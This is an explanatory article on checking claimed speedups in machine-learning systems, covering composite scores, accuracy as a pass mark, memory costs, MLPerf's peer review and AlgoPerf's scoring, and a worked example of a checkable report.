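Suppose the new engine gains some of its speed by storing the model's parameters in fewer bits. The team gives both engines the same 1,000 questions, and the old one answers 800 correctly and the new one 780. If each engine had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and a drop of 2 points could easily be chance.

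Because both engines answer the same questions, the team can compare the answers one by one. Suppose the new engine gets 30 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 10 right that the old one got wrong. If each of those 40 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the net difference would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 questions. The actual difference of 20 is more than three times that, so the loss of accuracy is probably real. The team can still report the speedup if it also reports the loss, which some users would accept.

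Tuning a kernel to one input size is also disputed. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, two of the six kernels that both reviewers flagged were tuned this way, and the researchers overruled the reviewers on both. Knowing the size in advance lets a compiler remove loop overhead and keep more data in the chip's fastest memory. Zhang and colleagues call this the main reason hand-written kernels outperform general libraries.

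Their argument works well for the first kernel, which was 2.2× as fast as PyTorch but handles only the 64 channels used in the test. Someone whose model always has 64 channels gets the full benefit. The second kernel, with a speedup of 1.7×, is harder to defend. At one step it handles at most 128 values, the number used in the test, but the original code's default is 512. A user who put it into a model with the default setting would get wrong answers and no warning. Both kernels would be fine if they rejected sizes they can't handle and the speedup claim stated the size it applies to.

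### Memory

A new version can also give correct answers faster by using more of another resource, as the invented engine does when it goes from 40 to 50 gigabytes of memory. Zhang and colleagues measured every kernel's peak memory use, which KernelBench had left out. GPT-5.5 was the best model, and 28% of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch. Its kernels saved memory on 82% of the single operations at Level 1 but on only 36% of the complete models at Level 3, where they used about 14% more memory on average.

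Using more memory doesn't guarantee more speed. Gemini 3 Flash's version of one small network needed 1.81× as much memory as PyTorch and ran at 0.26× the speed. A GPT-5.5 kernel for a single operation was 8.5× as fast as PyTorch and used less than half the memory.

A real speedup can still be useless if the faster version needs too much memory. A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory may run out of memory at a batch size the old one could handle. Reporting memory use in its own column lets readers check whether the new version fits on their hardware.

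### Why accuracy should be a pass mark

Suppose the team adds accuracy to its composite as a fifth metric, with a weight of 0.2, and scales down the other four weights so they total 0.8. The table shows the score if accuracy stays the same, halves or falls to zero.

| Correct answers, compared with the old engine | Score | Headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same number | 0.8 × 2.21 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.97 | 97% faster |
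| Half as many | 0.8 × 2.21 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.87 | 87% faster |
| None | 0.8 × 2.21 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.77 | 77% faster |

An engine that got every answer wrong would still be rated 77% faster. The team could also offset the loss of half the correct answers by cutting the time to first token from 100 to 93 milliseconds, a trade that no user would accept. With a geometric mean, an engine that was always wrong would score zero, but halving the accuracy would lower the score by only 13%.

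Setting a minimum standard for correctness prevents this trade. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, a kernel that fails the correctness check scores zero, however fast it is. The hypothetical team could require the new engine's accuracy to be within one percentage point of the old engine's, and calculate the composite only if it is. If users disagree about how much accuracy loss is acceptable, a separate accuracy column is better because each reader can apply their own limit.

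A stricter error limit can raise the average speedup by excluding slow kernels. Zhang and colleagues allowed errors of up to about 0.001, because a correct kernel may add numbers in a different order from PyTorch and round them differently. When they tried a limit of 0.0001, the share of Level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. Someone who saw only the second average would conclude that the model had beaten PyTorch. The kernels excluded by the stricter limit were mostly slow ones that add up very long lists of numbers. The two averages imply that the excluded kernels ran at roughly a sixth of PyTorch's speed.

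An average speedup over correct results needs the pass rate beside it. For example, GPT-5.5's average speedup of 1.63× at Level 2 in BF16 covers 84.5% of the problems, while its 32-bit average covers 99%.

The accuracy limit should also apply to the loss relative to the original system, not the previous release. Ten releases that each lose half a percentage point would all pass a one-point limit but together lose five points.

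## Whether anyone else has obtained the result

The team behind a new system can run every check described so far, but it may repeat any mistake it made in the original test. An outsider is less likely to do so. Outside checks take anywhere from a few minutes with a spreadsheet to thousands of hours of computing, and the quickest ones miss the most errors.

| What the checker does | What this can catch | What the team has to publish |
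| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculates the score | Arithmetic errors, results left out of the average | Every measurement for both systems, the weights and the formula |
| Reruns the code on the same hardware | Lucky runs, undocumented steps | Also the code and settings for both systems, the test inputs, and the exact hardware and software versions |
| Reruns the code on other hardware | Gains that depend on one chip | Also the source code and build instructions, so that the code can run elsewhere |
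| Tunes and tests both systems afresh | A weak baseline, a favourable choice of tests, errors in the original script | Also a full description of the method and of how the team tuned each side |

Suppose the team behind the invented engine publishes everything, including a test script that starts the old engine with prefix caching off. Someone who recalculates the score gets 2.21, as the team did. Someone who runs the script will again see the first token arrive about four times as fast, probably on other GPUs too. Only someone who sets up the old engine themselves and turns caching on will find the problem. The headline gain then falls from 121% to 11%.

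### Recalculating and rerunning

Software can do much of the recalculation. MLCommons, the non-profit that runs the MLPerf benchmarks for machine learning systems, has a program for entries to the newest of these benchmarks. It checks that the stated throughput agrees with the other figures in the entry, that completed and failed requests add up to the number sent, and that accuracy meets the target. The program would still accept logs that were wrong but internally consistent.

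Rerunning a test requires more from the developer. AMD publishes instructions for repeating its entries in MLPerf Inference v6.0, the April 2026 round of tests on trained models. The user needs the same AMD GPUs, and has to prepare a software container, download the model and dataset, and run the scripts. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that nine of AMD's partners, including Dell and Oracle, submitted results within 4% of AMD's own, so AMD's results are unlikely to come from a lucky run. But the partners do business with AMD and probably started from its software, so a mistake in that software could have affected all their results.

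Chen and colleagues, for example, reran code on other hardware by replaying expert patches on four kinds of cloud machine. The two studies that retuned AdamW and its rivals ran new tests of the methods.

### How MLPerf reviews a result

MLPerf is the best-established system for checking performance claims in machine learning. It has produced more than 90,000 results so far (MLCommons, 2026). A record 24 organisations took part in the April 2026 round, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026).

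MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes two main divisions that entrants can choose between. In the Closed division, everyone must use the same model as MLPerf's reference implementation. In the Open division, they may retrain the model or use a different one, so a fast result there may come from a smaller model rather than a better chip or engine.

Entrants run the tests on their own machines and then examine each other's work. These are the steps in the May 2024 version of MLPerf's rules, and later rounds may differ in detail:

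1. Each entrant submits its code, scripts, logs and a description of its system. Half an hour after the deadline, all entrants receive a summary of the results.
2. In the first week, each entrant reviews at least one other entry. An objection has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break.
3. In the second week, the entrant responds, and a review committee decides. It aims for "grudging consensus" and otherwise votes, with one vote per entrant. (If every other way of breaking a tie fails, a random number generator decides.)
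4. In the third week, entrants fix their code. If the committee rejects a fix, it can ask the entrant to withdraw the result or move it to the Open division.
5. In the fourth week, MLCommons publishes all the results at once, with the code.

Some entries also get an audit. Under MLPerf's audit guidelines, the auditor connects to the entrant's machine, compares the hardware with the description and reruns the same code, which takes at least four hours and sometimes several days.

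Any MLCommons member can challenge a result after publication if correcting a fault in it would lower performance by more than 5%. A committee screens the challenge and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. MLCommons keeps a public log of results that it has changed or invalidated. During the review, the committee may let a fault stand if it changes performance by less than 2%. The rules therefore allow faults large enough to account for a gap of 2% or 3% between two published results.

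In March 2026 MLCommons introduced MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark for services that run language models. It sends requests to a web address, so it can test a commercial service as easily as a machine in a laboratory. MLCommons planned to accept entries at any time from the second quarter of that year, instead of in two rounds a year, and to keep peer review and audits. The benchmark had reached version 1.0 by November, when NVIDIA (2026) announced its results.

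### The "unverified" label

Anyone can run an MLPerf benchmark, but only members of MLCommons and its test partners can submit results for review. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* (November 2025 version) require everyone else to put the word "unverified" next to each score and to add "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." A composite that a company calculates from reviewed results must carry the same labels. A company that breaks the rules has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also criticise the company publicly or bar it from future rounds.

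The "verified" label means only that a score was reviewed, and a verified score can still be used in a misleading comparison. AIwire (2025) reported two figures from NVIDIA in April 2025. The first was an unverified throughput of nearly 900,000 tokens per second for a system of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The second compared entries in that round, where the same kind of system had up to 30 times the throughput of NVIDIA's older H200 system. The older system has eight GPUs, so the newer one had nine times as many, and the gain per GPU was up to about 3.3×. MLCommons requires companies to state any difference in the number of chips, but readers still have to calculate the gain per chip themselves.

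The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) similarly criticises the April 2026 round. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios, and each emphasised the results that suited it.

### How AlgoPerf tests training methods

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, goes further than MLPerf because the organisers run the tests themselves. It measures how quickly an optimizer and its settings can train a model to a fixed quality. All entrants use the same models, data, software and GPUs. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* describes the first competition, which had eight training tasks and ran on eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The organisers took the median of five runs for each task and released the code and logs.

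The rules also limit tuning, which deals with the weakness in many earlier optimizer papers. There are two contests. In the external-tuning contest, the entrant names one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers try several settings from that range on each task and count the best one. In the self-tuning contest, any tuning has to happen during the training run and counts toward the measured time. An entrant can adjust the batch size for each task but nothing else.

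To combine the tasks, AlgoPerf uses performance profiles. A profile shows the share of tasks on which a method reached the target within τ times the fastest entrant's time, for every τ from 1 up to a limit. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that a method that was fastest on everything gets 1. A task on which a method took r times as long as the fastest entrant therefore contributes

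credit = (τ_max − r) / (τ_max − 1)

and the score is the average credit. A method gets no credit if it misses the target or if r exceeds the limit.

Suppose the limit is 4 and two methods compete on four tasks.

| Task | Method A | Method B | B's speedup over A | A's credit | B's credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 h | 25 h | 0.4× | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 h | 25 h | 0.4× | 1 | 0.5 |
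| 3 | 10 h | 25 h | 0.4× | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 30 h | 1 h | 30× | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 7.8× | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The arithmetic mean of the speedups would make B "680% faster", and even the geometric mean would put B ahead, at 1.18×. AlgoPerf ranks A first because it caps each task's score at 1, however large the margin.

The scoring method has two drawbacks. An entrant that narrowly misses the target gets no credit, and an entrant's score can fall when a faster one joins, because the fastest entrant on each task is the baseline. Scores from different rounds are therefore not comparable.

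### What held up in October 2026

Distributed Shampoo, which does extra matrix arithmetic at each step, won the external tuning category of the first competition. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual planned decline in the learning rate with a running average of the model's parameters, won the self-tuning category.

The current results date from October 2026 and cover only self-tuning. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested 13 entries on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs and added a ninth task, training a language model. A revised version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. It reached the target on six of the nine tasks, and on five of those it took less than 1.25 times as long as the fastest entrant.

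So the win survived a change of hardware and an extra task, but the advantage is less secure than two first places suggest. In the paper's list of entries, which appears to be in ranking order, a version of the same method written in another framework, JAX, is fifth, one place behind NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW and the baseline in the first competition. The paper attributes the gap between the two versions to differences in the frameworks' running times. The second-place entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Two of the paper's authors, Ahmed Khaled and Alice Yang, are also among the inventors of Schedule-Free AdamW. Public code and fixed hardware leave little room for favouritism, but confirmation by people unconnected with the method would be stronger evidence.

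Nobody retested Distributed Shampoo in this round, so its win still rests on the first competition.

AdEMAMix beat a tuned AdamW on language models in Semenov and colleagues' study. It also beat the baseline on the new language-model task, reaching the target in 27% of the allowed time compared with 38%, a speedup of about 1.4×. Two separate studies have now found a gain on language models. But AdEMAMix did poorly on other tasks and came 12th overall, so the results don't support a general claim of faster training.

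The results for Muon depend on how much tuning the rules allow. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of several methods and measured average speed relative to the time limits, partly by extrapolating unfinished runs. With the best settings for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With a single combination for all nine tasks, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW only to 0.99. The first pair of figures is more relevant to a company that trains one kind of model and has the budget to tune it. Muon also often came close to the target without reaching it, and it rose from sixth place to first when the researchers made the targets 12% easier.

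### When a retest fails

Testing a method afresh can also mislead, because the retester may do it badly. Two Muon entries in October 2026 scored 0.42 and 0.28. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time to see why. Moving the weaker entry to the other framework added 0.01 to its score, dividing the matrix arithmetic among the GPUs added 0.02, and changing the settings added 0.11, which is most of the difference.

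Someone who had tested only the weaker entry might have concluded that Muon's published gains were false. A failed retest is more convincing if the retester tried both the inventors' settings and newly tuned ones, which is possible only if the inventors published their settings.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

AlgoPerf also shows how careful reruns can miss an error. The second-place entry was supposed to be AdEMAMix, which adds a second, longer memory of past updates to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The entrant had set the phase-in to 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000. The second memory therefore had almost no effect, and the entry behaved like AdamW. Rerunning the same code would have confirmed second place every time. Kasimbeg and colleagues found the problem by comparing the setting with the length of the tasks.

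The original Schedule-Free AdamW entry had a subtler fault. The method trains one version of the model's parameters and evaluates another, a running average. Some models also collect statistics about their data during training and use them later for rescaling. The entry collected these statistics with the trained parameters but used them with the averaged ones, which badly hurt accuracy on an image task. Collecting them with the averaged parameters made training on that task stable, but the corrected entry still missed the target.

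The first fault made a method look better than it was, and the second made one look worse. The times were accurate in both cases, so someone who understood the method had to read the code to find the fault.

### Reviewers who are also competitors

Many of MLPerf's reviewers work for companies that compete with the entrant. The rules openly accept this. The committee relies on a "balance of interests", and members may vote on objections to their own entries. The advantage of using rivals is that they know the hardware, have a strong motive to find faults, and can see all the code.

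But rivals have little reason to object to a practice that they all use. Some submitters also have a stake in each other's results. Dell, Supermicro and others sell servers with NVIDIA's chips, and Google (2026) published ten results in the November 2026 training round, some on its own chips and some on NVIDIA's. The public can't judge how well the review system works, because the committee's deliberations are confidential and MLCommons eventually deletes the private repository that holds the objections. Publishing the code and logs at the end partly makes up for this by letting people outside the committee look for faults that the reviewers missed or tolerated.

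### Hardware that nobody else has

Very few organisations could repeat the largest runs. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports that NVIDIA scaled to as many as 10,240 GPUs in the November 2026 round. Even AlgoPerf takes a lot of compute to repeat. Its self-tuning time limits add up to about 111 hours on four GPUs for one pass through the nine tasks, and measuring the variation between runs would take more than one pass.

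MLPerf deals with scarce hardware by labeling each system according to its availability. An "Available" system must be on sale or for rent, and at least one outside customer must already have one. A "Preview" system must be resubmitted as Available, normally in the next round, with at least the same performance, or MLCommons marks the earlier result as invalid. The remaining category, for research and internal systems, allows private software, so outsiders may be unable to rerun those results.

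Someone without the resources to repeat the full experiment can run a smaller one. A smaller experiment is a good way to find out whether a method helps at all, but it is weaker evidence for a claim about large models, since the optimizer gains that Wen and colleagues measured shrank as the models grew. Repeating the test at three or four model sizes takes more compute but shows whether the gain shrinks with size.

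If even a small rerun is too expensive, a reader can use a training log that records the model's quality over time to check when the run reached its target and whether a slightly different target would have changed the winner. The log can't show whether the developer discarded other runs.

### Testing without the developer's help

Anyone who can buy access to a model service can test it, even if the provider doesn't publish code. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares commercial services with copies of the same models run by the testers. In November 2026, 24 of 103 services were less accurate than the testers' copy by a statistically significant margin. Possible causes include lower numerical precision, custom kernels, limits on answer length and bugs. Providers could have made some of those changes to gain speed, so speed claims for those 24 services need closer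 checking.

The other 79 services may still have lost some accuracy. The 95% confidence interval on the index averages about 4.3 points either way, so a service could lose two or three points without the test detecting it.

Commercial testers also need rules for dealing with the companies whose products they test. The testing firm Signal65 gives vendors five business days to point out factual errors before it publishes. Vendors can't veto a result or choose what the firm compares it with.

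## How to report a speedup so that others can check it

An outsider can check a speedup only if the developer publishes enough to work with. Most of the material costs nothing extra, because the team needed it to calculate the headline. A checkable report gives, in this order:

1. The measured value of each metric for both systems, in its own units.
2. The improvement ratio for each metric, including any ratio below 1.
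3. The baseline's name, version and settings, and what the team did to tune it.
4. The weights, the reason for choosing them, and the date the team fixed them.
5. The type of average.
6. The number of failures and what each one counts as.
7. The hardware, software versions, settings and test inputs for both systems.
8. The number of runs and the spread of the results.
9. The code and logs.

### Details that are easy to leave out

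Raw values come first because a relative figure can make an unusable system look good. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published tests of 12 systems for serving language models. One of them, LoongServe, reported its delay per input token in hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take nearly three hours to process before the answer began, so even a system twice as fast would be useless for chat.

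Fleming and Wallace, whose proof supports the geometric mean, also advised reporting the minimum and maximum with any average. For the invented engine, these are 0.80 and 4.00, so readers would have seen immediately that something got worse.

A good account of the baseline also separates the new idea from ordinary engineering. Agrawal and colleagues praise NanoFlow, a serving system with 1.91× the throughput of its baseline, for testing its parts separately. Its main idea, splitting each batch into smaller ones, added only 16% on its own. If the gains multiply, everything else contributed about 1.65×, and some of that might have worked as well in the baseline.

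A report should state how it counts failures, even when there are few. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the paper behind AlgoPerf, records a missed target as an infinite training time. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) requires testers to state whether requests per second include failed requests. Otherwise, an overloaded engine that immediately rejects half its requests could look very fast.

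The same draft points out that some engines send an empty first token before any real text, so testers have to specify which token stops the clock. A companion draft, Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving*, requires the name and version of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two tokenizers can cut the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which changes the tokens per second without changing how fast the text appears. (Both documents are proposals by one researcher, not adopted standards.)

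The number of runs needed depends on what the team is measuring. Heiser, an operating-systems researcher, tells students that a standard deviation above 1% "should ring alarm bells". Training a neural network is much noisier. The original rules in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) required five runs for image tasks and ten for other tasks, with the fastest and slowest dropped and the rest averaged. The organisers chose those numbers so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% for image tasks and 10% for other tasks.

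Results also vary between requests. When Agrawal and colleagues tested speculative decoding, the median time per token fell by a factor of 1.3, but the 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose by a factor of 1.16. Reporting only the median would have hidden this slowdown. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 measurements for an accurate 99th percentile.

Code and logs can reveal what the written report left out. The 2023 paper on vLLM didn't mention that all its tests used a fixed batch size of 8. Agrawal and colleagues found this only by examining the published test materials.

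### Eight errors in one headline

Heiser's *Systems Benchmarking Crimes* lists the errors he most often finds when reviewing papers. Reporting only "121% faster" involves at least eight of them.

| Error on Heiser's list | In the invented claim |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean of normalised scores | A score of 2.21, where the geometric mean gives 1.75 |
| Relative numbers only | A percentage without milliseconds, tokens or gigabytes |
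| Missing results for parts of the benchmark | No sign that the time per later token stayed the same |
| No proper baseline | An old engine with prefix caching off |
| Comparison only with one's own system | No results for any other team's engine |
| No check for losses elsewhere | No mention of the extra 10 GB of memory |
| No indication of significance | No repeated runs |
| Missing description of the test platform | No hardware or software versions |

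Heiser accepts that most performance techniques have drawbacks. A paper has to show that performance improves where it is supposed to and doesn't get significantly worse elsewhere, or that any loss is worth accepting. The team could probably justify the extra memory, but it has to report it to do so.

Another group published results for Heiser's own system without describing its settings, so readers couldn't tell whether it had been run properly. Heiser suspects it wasn't, perhaps because its debugging mode was left on. That mode was on by default, and turning it off makes the system much faster.

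### The claim rewritten

A checkable version has to use the tuned baseline, with prefix caching on in both engines. Assume that both engines also give equally accurate answers. The team could then write:

> For chat, version 2 of our engine starts answering 20% sooner than version 1 and produces 10% more tokens per second at full load, but it needs 25% more memory. Later tokens arrive at the same speed.

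The evidence would go directly underneath:

| Metric | Version 1 | Version 2 | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first token (median) | 125 ms | 100 ms | 1.25 | 1.23 to 1.27 |
| Throughput at full load | 1,000 tokens/s | 1,100 tokens/s | 1.10 | 1.08 to 1.12 |
| Time per later token | 20 ms | 20 ms | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Peak memory | 40 GB | 50 GB | 0.80 | Same in every run |
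| Complete answer of 101 tokens | 2.125 s | 2.100 s | 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.03 |

- **Baseline:** version 1 with prefix caching on and the batch size tuned for this test. With caching off, its first token takes 400 ms.
- **Conditions:** the same 80 GB GPU, driver, model and numerical precision for both versions. Eight simultaneous requests for the times, and a separate test at full load for throughput.
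- **Runs:** ten of each version in alternating order, with 1,000 requests per run. No requests failed.
- **Accuracy:** both versions answered 800 of the same 1,000 questions correctly.
- **Composite:** 1.10, the weighted geometric mean of the first four ratios. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The team chose them for a chat service, after seeing the results. Equal weights give 1.02.
- **Files:** a link to the code, settings, prompts and logs.

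The intervals are based on an assumed standard deviation of 2% across repeated timings. With that much noise, the team can be confident that the first token arrives sooner, but not that a complete answer of this length finishes sooner.

With the tuned baseline, the choice of average hardly matters any more, since an arithmetic mean would give 1.11 instead of 1.10.

The note about the weights is awkward but necessary, because the team in the invented example chose them after measuring. The team could leave out the composite, or set the weights now and use them for version 3.

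### What MLPerf and SPEC allow

MLPerf's organisers decided against an official composite score. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* explains that no set of weights would represent all users and that many entrants skip some tests. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) acknowledges a strong desire for a single number but calls the weighting of tasks "highly subjective". If a company designs a chip for vision, averaging in its translation results makes no sense.

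MLCommons lets others publish a composite of MLPerf scores if they cite the scores behind it and clearly describe how they combined them. They may not present the composite as an official or verified MLPerf result, even if every score in it has passed MLPerf's review.

SPEC has a similar rule. In its example, a gaming society combines weighted parts of two SPEC benchmarks into one score. The society may call the score "GamePerfMark" but not "SPECgame", because the society, not SPEC, chose the parts and weights.

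These rules make a composite easier to check, but they don't require it to be sensible. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims the best result among computers with Art Deco paint. That basis for comparison may be silly, but that alone doesn't break the rules as long as the company discloses it. Similarly, the invented team could publish a composite of MLPerf scores with weights chosen to make its engine look good, as long as it listed the weights.

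MLCommons calculates an overall score in one narrower case. Its *AI benchmark for personal computers* describes MLPerf Client, which combines results from five kinds of prompt, such as creative writing and code analysis, separately for each language model. The benchmark reports time to first token and tokens per second separately, so readers don't have to work out how many tokens per second make up for a longer wait.

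### When one number is enough

A headline can give separate measurements instead of a composite score, such as "First token 20% sooner, 25% more memory", and link to the details. Lack of space, the usual defence of a bare headline, justifies a short claim but not a composite one.

Simplicity is a better argument for a composite score, since most readers won't study five rows of figures, but a composite only looks simple. A reader can check "10% more tokens per second" with a stopwatch and a token counter, but can't check "121% faster" that way because the composite doesn't correspond to anything that can be timed.

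The hardest objection to answer is that people need to rank systems, because a buyer has to choose one. Often the buyer can rank them on a single relevant measurement. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* recommends that people who care about one kind of task use the raw training times for the test closest to their own work. A single measurement doesn't help someone who has to pick one system for several different jobs, or a competition organiser who needs a winner.

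A composite score is justified if the weights match a measured workload, the team fixed them before testing, and the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights. A sensitivity test checks the last condition. If the ranking changes, different users should choose different systems.

Even when weights are measured, a report needs to state their unit. *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026), another draft proposal, requires testers to state whether weights refer to requests or tokens. In its example, chat makes up 60% of the requests but only about 45% of the tokens. It also requires separate results for each type of request, since the total can hide a slowdown in one type.

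The unit can greatly change the size of a gain. Suppose a company's logs show that 90% of answers have 10 tokens after the first and 10% have 500. Compared with the tuned baseline, short requests drop from 0.325 to 0.300 seconds and long ones from 10.125 to 10.100. Averaging the two speedups by number of requests gives 1.075, or "7.5% faster". But 100 requests together take 128 seconds instead of 130.5, so total waiting time falls by about 2%. Both figures use weights from the same logs, but the 2% measures how much waiting the company will save.

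A composite can also be completely transparent and still suit only some users. UL Benchmarks' *How is the Procyon AI Text Generation Benchmark score calculated?* gives the whole formula for a commercial test of personal computers:

score = √((C₁ / time to first token) × (C₂ × tokens per second))

The constants depend on the language model. For Llama-3.1-8B, C₁ is 1,300 and C₂ is 5,000/160, so a computer that takes 0.26 seconds to produce the first token and then generates 160 tokens per second scores 5,000. Halving the time to first token or doubling the tokens per second raises the score by 41%. But for an answer with 500 tokens after the first, halving the time to first token saves about 4% of the total time, while doubling the tokens per second saves 46%. Because the formula is published, readers can calculate this instead of guessing, and can decide that the score isn't right for long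 answers.

### What to do when something is missing

Most published claims will omit at least one item on the list. They may still be true, and a reader can usually draw some conclusions from them.

| Missing item | What a reader can still conclude | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The score lies between the lowest and highest ratios. If the team published the ratios, readers can apply their own weights. | The weights, the reason for them, the date the team fixed them, and the score with equal weights |
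| Baseline | The new system beat something, which may have been old or badly tuned. Readers can still compare its raw values with those of their own system under similar conditions. | The baseline's name, version and settings, and a test against a tuned current release |
| Results for each metric | At least one metric improved by the headline amount or more. The others may have got worse. | Every value for both systems, including memory and accuracy |
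| Hardware | The new setup may be faster, but the software may not be the reason. | The chips, their number, the precision and the batch size for both systems, and a test of both on the same machine |
| Reproduction by outsiders | The developer reports a gain that nobody else has confirmed. Readers can check the arithmetic and whether the speed is physically possible. | Code, logs and test inputs, or a trial on the reader's own workload |
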